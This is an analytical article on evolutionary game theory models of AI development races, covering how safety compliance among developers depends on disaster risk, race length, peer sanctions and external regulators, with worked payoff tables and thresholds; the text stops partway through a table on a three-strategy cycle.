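# Evolutionary game models of safety compliance with and without an external regulator

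## What evolutionary game models assume about developers and sanctions

Evolutionary game theory models how behaviour spreads through a population when successful individuals multiply or attract imitators. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded it in 1973 with a study of contests between animals. Researchers have since applied it to cooperation among people, to climate change and, from 2019, to companies and states competing to build artificial intelligence.

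Safe development costs money and takes time, so a developer who skips the precautions saves both and may reach the market first. If every developer reasons that way, all of them may end up worse off. Researchers use the AI models to test whether rivals can hold one another to the precautions by penalising whoever skips them, or whether that takes an enforcer from outside the race. They measure compliance as either the share of developers who follow the precautions or the share of time the whole population spends following them.

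### Payoffs and the dilemma

Each model starts from a table of payoffs. Two developers meet, and each plays either SAFE (follow the precautions, at a cost and more slowly) or UNSAFE (skip them). The table lists what the developer in the row earns from each pairing. These numbers are only an illustration:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | 4 | 0 |
| **UNSAFE** | 3 | 2 |

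Two SAFE developers earn 4 each and two UNSAFE developers earn only 2 each, so both would prefer that everyone complied. But a SAFE developer who meets an UNSAFE one earns nothing, so complying is risky when a developer doesn't know what its rival will do.

In game theory, a social dilemma is a situation in which joint restraint gives the best payoff but individual incentives work against it. The order of the four payoffs determines how strong those incentives are. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) analyze three cases in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. The table above is a Stag Hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. Raising the 3 to a 5 makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which UNSAFE gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. In the third case, the Snowdrift game, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other.

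### Copying in place of calculation

Classical game theory assumes that both players in this table are fully rational and that each knows the other is too. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, object that A then has to think about B, who is thinking about A, and so on without end. Even perfect reasoning wouldn't settle the Stag Hunt, because SAFE is the best reply to SAFE and UNSAFE is the best reply to UNSAFE. Both outcomes are stable, and the table alone gives no reason to expect one over the other.

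In evolutionary game models, a developer tends to copy another that is doing better, rather than calculating its best strategy. The payoff, which in biology represents reproductive success, here represents success that others imitate. In both settings, a strategy's success depends on how many others use it, which Han (2022) calls frequency-dependent selection in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*.

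Copying requires much less reasoning from a developer than full rationality does, but the developer must be able to see the strategy it copies. The models therefore assume that rivals can observe one another's safety practices and profits, even in set-ups where violations are detected only some of the time. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) combines these two assumptions.

### From one imitation to long-run compliance

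Most of the AI models use a method for finite populations. Take Z developers (Z is 100 in *To regulate or not*). Each one's success is its average payoff against all the others. If k developers play strategy A and the rest play B, an A player earns

P_A = [(k − 1) × π(A,A) + (Z − k) × π(A,B)] / (Z − 1)

where π(A,B) is the table's payoff to A against B. The k − 1 is there because no developer plays against itself.

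At each step, chance picks two developers. The first has payoff f₁ and the second f₂, and the first adopts the second's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁)))

This is the Fermi rule, named after a function in statistical physics. The strength of selection, β, sets how strongly payoff differences affect copying. At β = 0, the first developer switches with probability 50% whatever the payoffs. If the second developer earns 2 units more, the first switches with probability 55% at β = 0.1 and 88% at β = 1, and almost always switches at β = 10. So at moderate β, developers sometimes copy a worse performer, and in a small population these mistakes can decide the outcome.

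β means nothing apart from the units of payoff. As *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) shows, multiplying every payoff by some factor has the same effect as multiplying β by it, while adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing. This matters for reading the AI papers. A β of 0.1 looks like weak selection, but at one of the main settings in *To regulate or not* two SAFE developers earn about 51 units each per round, and gaps of tens of units between strategies make copying nearly deterministic.

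If developers only copy one another, they eventually all play the same strategy and have nothing else to copy. Modellers therefore add exploration (called mutation in biology), meaning that developers occasionally switch strategy at random. If exploration is rare enough, each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so the population never holds more than two strategies at once. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* could not handle its sixteen strategies without this simplification.

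The chance that a single explorer's strategy takes over the whole population is its fixation probability, ρ. Write T⁺(j) for the probability that the number of players using the new strategy rises from j to j + 1 in one step, and T⁻(j) for the probability that it falls to j − 1. Then

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σᵢ Πⱼ T⁻(j)/T⁺(j)), with i running from 1 to Z − 1 and j from 1 to i

Traulsen and Hauert derive this from the fact that the chance of takeover from j players is a weighted average of the chances from j − 1, j and j + 1. The gain in that chance from each additional player is therefore the previous gain times T⁻(j)/T⁺(j). The gains add up to 1, because the chance is 0 with no players and 1 with Z players, and this fixes the first gain, which is ρ. Under the Fermi rule, T⁻/T⁺ reduces to e^(−β × payoff difference), so the payoffs enter the formula directly. If payoffs make no difference, every ratio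 is 1 and ρ is 1/Z, the benchmark for takeover by chance alone.

For the table above, with Z = 100 and β = 0.1, a lone SAFE developer among 99 UNSAFE ones has about a 1 in 38,000 chance that its strategy will take over the population. For a lone UNSAFE developer among 99 SAFE ones, the chance is about 1 in 210, some 180 times higher. Both are below the 1 in 100 expected from random drift alone.

Each takeover moves the population from one uniform state to another, and the fixation probabilities determine how often this happens. The next state depends only on the present one, so the sequence of states is a Markov chain. Its stationary distribution is the share of time the population spends in each state over the long run. With two strategies, the share of time in the all-SAFE state is ρ(SAFE) / [ρ(SAFE) + ρ(UNSAFE)], or about 0.5% here.

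An "unsafe frequency" of 98% in one of these papers therefore means that the simulated population spends 98% of its time in states where every developer is unsafe. It doesn't mean that 98 in 100 developers are cutting corners on a given day, and it doesn't predict what one company will decide. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares the evolutionary predictions with how language models play, also distinguishes strategy frequencies from single decisions.

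### The risk-dominance test

Many of the thresholds in the AI papers come from a shortcut. In a large population, strategy A is likelier to take over from B than B is from A when

π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B)

A strategy that passes the test is risk-dominant, meaning it earns more than the other against an even mix of the two. In the example, SAFE scores 4 + 0 = 4 and UNSAFE scores 3 + 2 = 5, so SAFE fails, even though everyone would earn twice as much under universal compliance as under universal violation.

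Now suppose an external regulator, meaning a body outside the race that can penalise developers and does not compete with them, deducts a fixed penalty from every UNSAFE developer in every encounter. The test and the full calculation for Z = 100 give:

| Penalty | Test, SAFE against UNSAFE | Time all-SAFE, β = 0.1 | Time all-SAFE, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 against 5 | 0.5% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 4 against 4 | 44% | 49% |
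| 1 | 4 against 3 | 99% | 62% |

The tipping penalty is 0.5 in both columns. The compliance figures on either side of it are wildly different. Traulsen and Hauert show why the threshold is so steady: under the Fermi rule, the ratio of the two fixation probabilities depends on β only through a multiplier in the exponent, so β changes how lopsided the result is and leaves its direction alone. A threshold in this literature therefore deserves more weight than a percentage, which the modeller could have moved a long way by picking another β. (At the tie itself SAFE gets slightly less than half the time. That is a leftover of finite size: no developer meets itself, and this costs most to the strategy that does best against its own kind.)

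Safety can still be unlikely to spread when the test is met. With a penalty of 1, a lone SAFE developer takes over only about once in 250 attempts. SAFE prevails in the long run because a lone UNSAFE developer now takes over only about once in 28,000 attempts.

### Large populations and the replicator equation

For very large populations modellers usually switch to the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄)

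Here xᵢ is the share of the population playing strategy i, πᵢ is its payoff and π̄ is the average payoff. A strategy's share grows if its payoff is above average and shrinks if it is below, and chance plays no part. With x as the share of SAFE developers, the example becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3x − 2). SAFE spreads if it starts above two thirds of the population and dies out if it starts below. The penalty of 1 lowers that tipping point to one third. The risk-dominant strategy is the one that takes over from more than half of the possible starting points.

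The two methods can give very different answers for the same payoff table. If 80% of the population starts SAFE and there is no penalty, the replicator equation predicts that the population will move to full compliance and stay there. Under the finite method, the population spends 99.5% of its time all-UNSAFE, because exploration and chance runs of copying eventually carry it over the tipping point, and it crosses towards UNSAFE far more easily than it crosses back. Neither answer is a mistake, because the replicator equation describes where an industry goes from its current state, while the finite method's stationary distribution describes an average over a period that may be much longer than any race.

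The conflict is sharper in games with a stable mixture of strategies, such as the Snowdrift game. There the replicator equation predicts lasting coexistence, whereas a finite population without exploration must end up uniform. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco simulated 20 players in such a game, with the balance point at nine cooperators. At β = 0.05 the cooperators took over in about 15% of cases, and it hardly mattered whether they started as a quarter of the population or three quarters. At β = 0.1 the figure fell to about 2%. These takeovers can take an extremely long time, because the waiting time grows exponentially with population size and with β. An analyst who assumes that exploration is rarer than these takeovers will report time spent in uniform states, when an observer would see only the mixture.

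*Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) notes that the Fermi rule does not reduce to the standard replicator equation even when chance plays no role, and matches its form only under weak selection. With two strategies, this difference affects the speed of change but not its direction or the resting points.

### Four ways to enforce

The models differ most in who imposes the penalty and who pays for it.

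Without enforcement, the payoff table is unchanged, and a developer can respond to an UNSAFE rival only by becoming UNSAFE itself.

Peer sanctions come from other developers, who usually give up some of their own payoff to impose them. A developer might refuse to share knowledge with a violator, or damage its reputation so that it struggles to recruit. If a SAFE developer in the example gives up 0.5 to penalize an UNSAFE rival, the test compares 4 − 0.5 with 5 minus the penalty. The penalty must therefore exceed 1.5, three times what the external regulator needed. It has to be larger because the punisher loses payoff and because two UNSAFE developers who meet have no reason to punish each other, which leaves half of the violations in an even mix unpunished. Peer sanctions must also survive second-order free riders, developers who comply but leave the punishing to others.

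In pool punishment, developers pay in advance into a common fund for a body that will sanction violators. They owe the fee even when nobody violates, so a fully compliant population is slightly poorer than it would be without the fund. Each developer still chooses whether to contribute.

With an external regulator, developers no longer make that choice. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, compare sanctions by a co-player with sanctions by a third party outside the race, such as the European Union or the United Nations. Because the third party is not racing, its sanctions slow only the violator. *Trust or Check?* (2026), a model of AI users and developers, likewise makes regulation part of the rules of the game by building it into the payoffs. Some work on cooperation in general does include the enforcer's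 expenses. For example, *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* minimises the institution's costs while keeping the incentive above a required strength.

Including the regulator as a penalty in the payoffs is convenient, but it hides details such as how often violations are detected and punished. If the regulator detects only half of violations, a penalty of 1 averages 0.5 per violation, which returns the example to a tie. If it detects violations but takes no action, the expected penalty is zero.

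### The 2019 research agenda

The AI strand of this work began with *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, a 2019 position paper by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts that set out a programme for comparing peer and institutional incentives in a race between AI teams. It started from the record of treaties on climate, fisheries and timber, which are hard to monitor and enforce because the parties are sovereign. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had published a game model of an AI race in 2016, but its teams did not adapt their strategies over time and it did not examine incentives. Models of climate cooperation could not simply be reused either, because a failure to prevent climate change harms everyone, while the 2019 paper assumes that the risk in an AI race falls more heavily on the team that ignored the precautions.

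The programme had three parts: baseline models of the race, then peer and group incentives, then institutional incentives, alone and combined with peer sanctions. Because institutions cost money to set up and maintain, Han and colleagues wanted to identify when peer sanctions work well enough to make them unnecessary, and to avoid over-regulating AI development from the start. They drew on earlier research on cooperation for two requirements of an effective incentive. It must grow with the severity of the violation, and it must reduce the target's payoff much more than the provider's. They also saw an advantage in institutions, which alone can observe the whole population and adjust their incentives. They proposed extending a policy that rewards compliance while it is rare and switches to punishing violations once compliance is common.

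The 2026 review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes an emerging body of models of AI development and regulation, but still finds few attempts to quantify the effects of proposed regulation.

The agenda included a preliminary result for two teams. In ordinary repeated games, a player who cooperates first and then copies the other's last move tends to do well, because the threat of retaliation discourages the other from defecting. In the AI race, that strategy lost, and teams that always played UNSAFE dominated across a wide range of settings when the prize for winning was large. This happened because a team that plays SAFE in the first round has already fallen behind a faster rival. Han and colleagues concluded that measures to promote safety would have to act on the speed of development.

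## The AI race when nobody can be sanctioned

Han and colleagues built the agenda's baseline model in *To regulate or not*, which appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in a journal in 2020. They had no data on how developers trade safety against speed, so they used the model to work out when a race would push developers into unsafe behaviour. In the journal version, they point out that believing there is a race can lead developers to neglect precautions, even if there isn't one.

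### The rules of the race

Two developers compete for a dominant position in some field of AI, which takes W development steps to reach. In each round, both choose SAFE or UNSAFE. A SAFE developer pays a safety cost c and advances one step. An UNSAFE developer avoids this cost and advances s steps, where s > 1 is the speed advantage. A developer that always plays SAFE therefore finishes in W rounds, and one that always plays UNSAFE finishes in W/s.

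In every round, the two developers split the market's revenue, b, in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first also wins a prize, B, which they share if they finish together.

Skipping the precautions makes a developer faster but risks a disaster. A developer that skips them in every round has a probability p_r of losing everything it gained. Skipping them in half of the rounds halves that probability.

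The 2019 version also includes a chance of detection in each round. A detected developer earns no revenue in that round, but it keeps its lead and can still win the prize. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, left detection out, which gives a race without any sanctions. Each developer's payoff per round, before the prize and the disaster risk, is then:

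| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| **UNSAFE** | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, which are standard settings in the 2019 paper, a SAFE developer earns 1 against a SAFE rival and 0.6 against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE developer earns 2.4 against a SAFE rival and 2 against an UNSAFE one.

The table for the whole race adds the prize and the disaster risk. It compares developers who play the same way throughout, and it averages their earnings over the rounds that the race lasts:

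| | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Always SAFE** | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| **Always UNSAFE** | (1 − p_r) × [sB/W + sb/(s + 1)] | (1 − p_r) × [sB/(2W) + b/2] |

The prize is worth sB/W per round to an UNSAFE winner because the race ends after W/s rounds. With B = 10,000, W = 100 and a disaster risk of 0.6, a SAFE developer earns 51 against a SAFE rival and 0.6 against an UNSAFE one, while an UNSAFE developer earns 61 and 30.8 respectively. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma because an UNSAFE developer earns more than a SAFE one against either kind of rival, yet two SAFE developers each earn more than two UNSAFE ones.

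### Two thresholds and three zones

Two comparisons determine whether a race needs any intervention. One is whether developers earn more when all of them are SAFE than when all of them are UNSAFE:

B/(2W) + b/2 − c > (1 − p_r) × [sB/(2W) + b/2]

In a short race for a large prize, B/W is much larger than b, so the revenue and cost terms hardly matter. Dropping them and dividing by B/(2W) leaves 1 > (1 − p_r)s, or

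p_r > 1 − 1/s

The other comparison is the risk-dominance test, which shows whether imitation favours SAFE. Against an even mix of rivals, a SAFE developer wins half the prize from a SAFE rival and nothing from an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE developer wins the whole prize from a SAFE rival and half from an UNSAFE one, and it wins s times as fast. So SAFE passes the test when B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W), which gives

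p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 is there because an UNSAFE developer can expect three times as much of the prize. For s = 1.5 the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, and they divide the possible races into three zones:

| Zone | Disaster risk at s = 1.5 | Developers jointly earn more if | Imitation favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation zone | below 0.33 | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| Dilemma zone | 0.33 to 0.78 | SAFE | SAFE loses to UNSAFE |
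| Compliance zone | above 0.78 | SAFE | SAFE |

On this account, there is reason to intervene only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone, the danger of losing everything already keeps developers careful. In the innovation zone, forcing them to be careful would reduce their earnings. Han and colleagues found the same boundaries when they varied the strength of selection from 0.001 to 0.1.

A larger speed advantage raises both thresholds. At s = 3 they are 0.67 and 0.89, and the dilemma zone is narrower only because the innovation zone now covers much of its former range.

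Within the zone, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma when the disaster risk is below 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 at s = 1.5. A lone violator then gains even when everyone else complies. Above that risk, the race is a Stag Hunt. At a risk of 0.75, for example, the replicator equation predicts that a large industry would stay SAFE if about 60% of developers started SAFE. Getting enough developers to start SAFE could then be sufficient, without permanent enforcement.

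Even in the compliance zone, developers may not choose SAFE. At a disaster risk of 0.9, UNSAFE is still the best reply to an UNSAFE rival, because a SAFE developer who loses the race earns almost nothing. If fewer than about 17% of developers start out SAFE, the replicator equation predicts that the rest will keep choosing UNSAFE. The finite-population method predicts compliance here, but only as a long-run average.

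### What the thresholds leave out

"Jointly better" counts only the developers' own payoffs and leaves out users, workers and the public, though a later model adds harm to outsiders. At s = 3 and a disaster risk of 0.6, two UNSAFE developers average about 61 units per round, while two SAFE developers average 51. The race therefore falls in the innovation zone, even though each UNSAFE developer has a 60% chance of losing everything.

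The innovation zone also depends on averaging earnings per round. Two UNSAFE developers win the same prize as two SAFE ones and earn more per round only because they win it in fewer rounds. If developers cared about their total earnings from the race, SAFE would be jointly better at almost any disaster risk, so the innovation zone would practically disappear. Imitation would then favour SAFE above a risk of about two thirds, whatever the speed advantage. Averaging per round makes sense if a developer that finishes early can go straight on to another race of the same kind, but less sense for a prize that can be won only once.

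Another assumption that works against SAFE is that a SAFE player gets no part of the prize even when its UNSAFE rival wins and then suffers a disaster. If the SAFE player could instead carry on and win the prize after W rounds, imitation at s = 1.5 would favour SAFE above a disaster risk of 0.54 rather than 0.78. This would make the dilemma zone much smaller.

### Why copying a rival's last move doesn't help

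In a long repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who copies the other's last move does worse than a permanent defector only in the first round. That loss is trivial compared with what the player gains by cooperating steadily with other copiers.

Han and colleagues gave developers the same option in the full race model, where a copier facing an UNSAFE rival loses the prize by playing SAFE in the first round. At s = 1.5, the rival advances 1.5 steps in that round while the copier advances 1. The copier then switches to UNSAFE, but both now advance 1.5 steps per round, so it stays half a step behind until the end and the rival takes the whole prize.

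Retaliation barely hurts the rival. In a race of 100 steps, the copier's switch to UNSAFE cuts the rival's revenue from 2.4 to 2 per round, before accounting for the disaster risk, but does not affect the prize, which is worth 150 per round to the winner. The copier's own earnings rise from 0.6 to about 2 per round, which is also negligible beside the prize. The copier's threshold against UNSAFE is therefore the same as that of a developer who is always SAFE, 1 − 1/(3s). Han and colleagues confirm that adding the copier to the race without detection does not make the race safer.

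To deter a violator, rivals would have to take away its lead or its prize, and matching its speed does neither.

### Long races

A race counts as long in this model if the prize, spread over its W rounds, is small compared with the revenue b from each round. With a prize of 10,000 and revenue of 4 per round, the prize per round equals the revenue when the race lasts 2,500 rounds. In a race of a million rounds, the prize adds 0.01 per round, so being first hardly matters and developers effectively compete for revenue.

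Without detection, two SAFE developers each earn 1 per round, and two UNSAFE developers each earn 2 × (1 − p_r). Both therefore earn more if both play SAFE when the disaster risk, p_r, exceeds 2c/b, which is 0.5 at the standard settings. The speed advantage doesn't affect this comparison because two equally fast developers split the revenue equally.

Retaliation is more useful in a long race. A developer who is always SAFE earns 0.6 per round against an UNSAFE rival, while a copier soon earns about 2. Imitation favours always playing SAFE only when the disaster risk is above 0.64, but it favours the copier above 0.25. When the risk is between 0.25 and 0.5, the dilemma is therefore reversed, since developers end up SAFE although they would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that policy might have to encourage risk-taking in such races.

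That conclusion is weaker than it looks for races without detection, because the payoff table assigns the copier no disaster risk against an UNSAFE rival, even though it plays UNSAFE in every round but the first. If it faced the same risk as other developers who play UNSAFE that often, its threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. SAFE becomes jointly better at that same point, so the reversed dilemma would vanish. Reciprocity would still help, because unconditional SAFE play requires a higher threshold of 0.64.

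The case for the reversed dilemma is stronger when violations can be detected. In a long race with a detection rate of 50% per round, imitation favours SAFE at every level of disaster risk, although developers would jointly earn more by being UNSAFE at any risk below 0.33. Detection has a strong effect because a detected developer loses that round's revenue, and revenue makes up nearly all of the potential winnings in a long race. In a short race, the same detection rate doesn't change the thresholds, because a detected developer can still collect the prize. Taking away its revenue in later rounds as well doesn't change them either.

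Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) drew a policy lesson from this in an article for general readers. They argued that regulators should find out how long different AI races are likely to last and set different rules for each, and that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate. To apply this advice, a regulator would also have to estimate what winning is worth compared with ordinary sales, because the larger the prize, the longer a race can last and still count as short. Han and colleagues note that experts disagree widely even about the timing.

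The length of a race may also depend on how developers behave, but the model does not include this effect. Han and colleagues suggest that repeated discoveries of unsafe work or a loss of public trust in AI could delay the finish. They add that a goal such as artificial general intelligence might require the results of several races of different lengths, whereas their model has only one race.

### More racers and shared setbacks

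With more than two developers in a short race, the point at which SAFE becomes jointly better stays at 1 − 1/s. Everyone still splits the same prize, and UNSAFE developers still win it s times as fast. But imitation now favours SAFE only when

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s)

where N is the number of racers and H_N is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The sum appears because an UNSAFE developer takes the whole prize if it is the only violator, half of it if there are two, and so on. A SAFE developer wins something only if every racer is SAFE, and then it gets just 1/N of the prize. For two racers N × H_N is 3, which gives the earlier formula.

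At s = 1.5 the threshold rises from 0.78 with two racers to 0.88 with three, 0.94 with five and 0.98 with ten. With ten racers, almost the whole range of disaster risk above 0.33 produces a dilemma. One violator is enough to deprive all the SAFE developers of the prize, and a larger field is more likely to contain one.

In a long race, extra competitors also make safety less attractive for the group. The market's revenue b stays the same, but every SAFE developer pays the full cost c. If N × c exceeds b, an industry of SAFE developers loses money, and developers are jointly better off being UNSAFE even if disaster is nearly certain. This result assumes the market stays the same size as developers join, which may not suit a growing industry.

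In the model so far, a disaster hurts only the developer who caused it. Han and colleagues also tried versions in which the SAFE rival loses some or all of its earnings too. In a short race this changes almost nothing, because a SAFE developer who faces an UNSAFE rival earns only about 0.6 per round and has little to lose.

In a long race, shared setbacks make UNSAFE behaviour more common. Being careful no longer protects a developer from its rival's disaster, so it has less reason to take precautions. The threshold at which SAFE becomes jointly better stays the same, because it depends on comparing an all-SAFE industry with an all-UNSAFE one, and the reversed dilemma shrinks or disappears. Han and colleagues count this as an improvement in social welfare, but their measure includes only the developers' earnings, so it is an improvement only for them.

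### Ethics guidelines without enforcement

Some safety commitments are not part of a race for one prize. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models whether AI researchers would follow ethics guidelines that nobody enforces. It cites a survey that found 84 documents with ethics principles for AI, 88% of them released since 2016, and a 2018 study in which ethical codes had virtually no effect on the behaviour of technology professionals.

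In the model, a population of 100 divides into groups of up to 20, which might be laboratories or university departments. Each member starts with an endowment of 1, and following the guideline uses up a fraction c of it. If enough members of a group comply, everyone in the group keeps what they have left. If too few do, everyone loses a fraction m of the endowment with probability r. Both r and m reflect members' beliefs about the danger, which may be wrong.

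Only the product of r and m affects the result. A 1% chance of losing everything therefore has the same effect as a certain loss of 1%.

A member who violates the guideline always saves c, whether or not the group succeeds. Complying pays only if the member's own choice might carry the group over the threshold. On average, then, it pays when

r × m × (chance that the group is exactly one complier short) > c

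This chance depends on the size of the group and on how many people in the population already comply. Suppose that half of a group must comply and that r × m is 0.5. At the most favourable level of compliance, the formula gives:

| Group size | Chance that one member's choice is decisive | Cost below which complying can pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% of endowment |
| 4 | 44% | 22% |
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
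| 20 | 18% | 9% |

At other levels of compliance, the chance is smaller. When almost nobody complies, a group of 20 is hardly ever one complier short of ten, so complying wastes money and universal violation is stable. If the cost is low enough, a mixture of compliers and violators can also be stable. LaCroix and Mohseni count the mixture as a success only if the population spends most of its time near it. They find that universal compliance is rarely the only stable outcome, and that even a low cost does not guarantee success.

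Small groups, a high perceived danger, a low threshold and guidelines that are easy to follow therefore all favour compliance. LaCroix and Mohseni also claim to prove that any increase in group size weakens selection for compliance. This is usually true, but not always, because the required number of compliers is a whole number. If half the group must comply, moving from four members to five raises the requirement from two to three. In a population where 80% already comply, this raises the chance that one member's choice is decisive from about 10% to 15%.

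As in the race models, the time shares depend on how noisy the copying is. Here the strength of selection is 5, and members explore at random 10% of the time. A member who sees someone earning 0.1 more, a tenth of the endowment, copies that person with a probability of only 62%. Other settings could therefore change whether a mixture counts as a success.

LaCroix and Mohseni apply the results to a recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO was then drafting for its 193 member states. They advise starting with a few modest demands, because a package of many proposals is harder to accept, and they would let states decide how to meet those demands. They also favour voluntary participation because it lets states willing to comply find one another. However, the model treats ratifying the document as cooperating and assumes that states that agree to comply will do so, which is uncertain without enforcement.

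They also suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it, because too little cooperation is worse than unnecessary cooperation. This fits awkwardly with a model in which developers copy whoever earns most, because a loss that is feared but hasn't happened doesn't show up in a rival's earnings.

The advice to work in small groups holds only if the damage from a failure stays inside the group. In the model, a laboratory that ignores the guideline puts only its own members at risk, so each member of a small laboratory has a real influence on its own outcome. If one laboratory's failure harms all the others, they share a single threshold, and dividing them into small groups gives no member more influence.

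## Sanctions imposed by the developers themselves

In the race without sanctions, a SAFE developer could respond to a violation only by becoming UNSAFE too, and the violator kept its lead and the prize. Han and colleagues, in their paper on positive and negative incentives, added the option of slowing an unsafe rival down, which also slows the SAFE developer that uses it.

### What a sanction between developers is

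The punisher, a new type of developer, plays SAFE in every round. If its rival played UNSAFE in the previous round, the punisher cuts the rival's speed by s_β and its own speed by s_α. The violator then advances s − s_β steps per round and the punisher 1 − s_α. A speed of zero means no progress, and a negative speed means the sanction destroys work already done. The penalty stays the same size however often the rival has violated.

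Han and colleagues' examples of peer sanctions include reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, and refusing to collaborate or share knowledge with companies that don't follow the same principles. A developer can refuse to collaborate without anyone's help, but a report to the authorities slows the violator only if the authorities act on it, so the model's peer sanction already relies partly on an enforcer outside the race.

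A developer might also slow a rival for worse reasons, for example with a cyberattack meant to gain a lead. Han and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their model, in which only SAFE developers impose sanctions, and only on UNSAFE ones, who can't retaliate.

### When both lose the same speed

Suppose that the sanction costs both developers the same speed, so s_α = s_β, and that this loss is smaller than s. The violator is still faster than the punisher and still wins, but it takes longer. It advances s steps in the first round, before the sanction begins, and s − s_α steps in every round after that. The race therefore lasts

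r = 1 + (W − s)/(s − s_α) = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α)

rounds, and the violator's prize is worth B/r per round instead of sB/W.

Against an even mix of both types, a punisher wins half the prize from another punisher, which is worth B/(2W) per round, and nothing from a violator. A violator wins the whole prize from a punisher and half from another violator, but keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p_r. If the prize is large enough to ignore revenue and safety costs, punishers pass the risk-dominance test when

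B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × [B/r + sB/(2W)]

Dividing both sides by B/(2W) gives

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r)

Han and colleagues leave the condition in this form. It becomes easier to read when the race has many steps, because r is then close to W/(s − s_α), and the condition is approximately

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2s_α)

With no sanction, this is the earlier threshold of 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5 and a race of 100 steps, larger sanctions have these effects:

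| Speed lost by each | Violator's speed | Rounds until the violator wins | Disaster risk above which punishers pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 1 | about 100 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 395 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0 | never | 0.33 |

Including revenue and safety costs at the standard settings raises the 0.60 to about 0.62.

Han and colleagues write that the condition is easier to meet when r is smaller. This appears to be a slip, because a smaller r raises the threshold. Their advice to slow the opponent as much as possible is consistent with the formula, since a stronger sanction makes r larger.

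If the sanction takes away at least s from both developers, neither finishes. The violator earns nothing, and the punisher loses its safety cost c every round. Punishers pass the test whenever the disaster risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is true throughout the dilemma zone.

In most models of cooperation, punishment helps only if it hurts the target much more than the punisher. Han and colleagues point out that in their race model even an inefficient sanction can make developers safer. But this result depends on averaging earnings per round, because a sanction that slows both developers by the same amount, if that amount is less than s, only delays the violator's prize. If developers counted total earnings, the threshold would stay at about two thirds for every such sanction.

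The result also depends on each race having only two developers. A punisher that gives up all its speed to stop a violator loses little, since it would have lost to that violator anyway. If a third developer were in the race, the punisher's sacrifice would let that developer win the prize.

### When the sanction changes who wins

A sanction has a much larger effect when it slows the punisher a little and the violator a lot. The punisher overtakes the violator when its reduced speed, 1 − s_α, is greater than the violator's, s − s_β, apart from a small correction for the first round. The violator's loss of speed must therefore exceed the punisher's by more than s − 1, the violator's original lead per round, which is 0.5 when s = 1.5.

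If a sanction reduces the punisher's speed by 0.2 and the violator's by 1, the punisher moves at 0.8 and the violator at 0.5. The punisher then finishes the 100 steps after about 125 rounds and takes the entire prize. It earns about 82 per round, compared with 51 against another SAFE developer, with whom it would have to share the prize. The violator earns about 1.5.

At this setting, punishing a violator is profitable, which solves the problem of motivating punishers but also gives developers a reason to accuse innocent rivals. The model excludes false accusations by assumption.

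Passing the test against violators doesn't guarantee compliance, because there are also SAFE developers who never punish. With all three types in a population of 100 and a strength of selection of 0.01, the formulas of Han and colleagues give these shares of time in the all-UNSAFE state:

| Speed lost by punisher and violator | Who wins | Disaster risk 0.2 | Disaster risk 0.65 | Disaster risk 0.75 |
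|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishers available | Violator | almost 100% | almost 100% | 96% |
| 1 and 1 | Violator, later | almost 100% | 99% | 49% |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | Nobody | almost 100% | 97% | 31% |
| 0.2 and 1 | Punisher | 5% | 2% | under 1% |

At a disaster risk of 0.65, a sanction that makes the punisher and the violator each lose 1 is enough for punishers to pass the test against violators, but the population still consists of violators 99% of the time. The exact percentages depend on the strength of selection, though they differ widely between equal sanctions and those that take little from the punisher and a lot from the violator.

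### The cycle among three types

Han and colleagues trace this result to a cycle. Violators replace SAFE developers who don't punish, punishers replace violators, and SAFE developers who don't punish then drift back in among the punishers. The payoffs per round at a disaster risk of 0.65, with an equal loss of 1, show how it works:

| | Rival SAFE, never punishes | Rival UNSAFE | Rival punisher |
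|---|---|---|---|
| **SAFE, never punishes** | 51 | 0.6 | 51 |
| **UNSAFE** | 53.3 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| **Punisher** | 51 | −1.0 | 51 |

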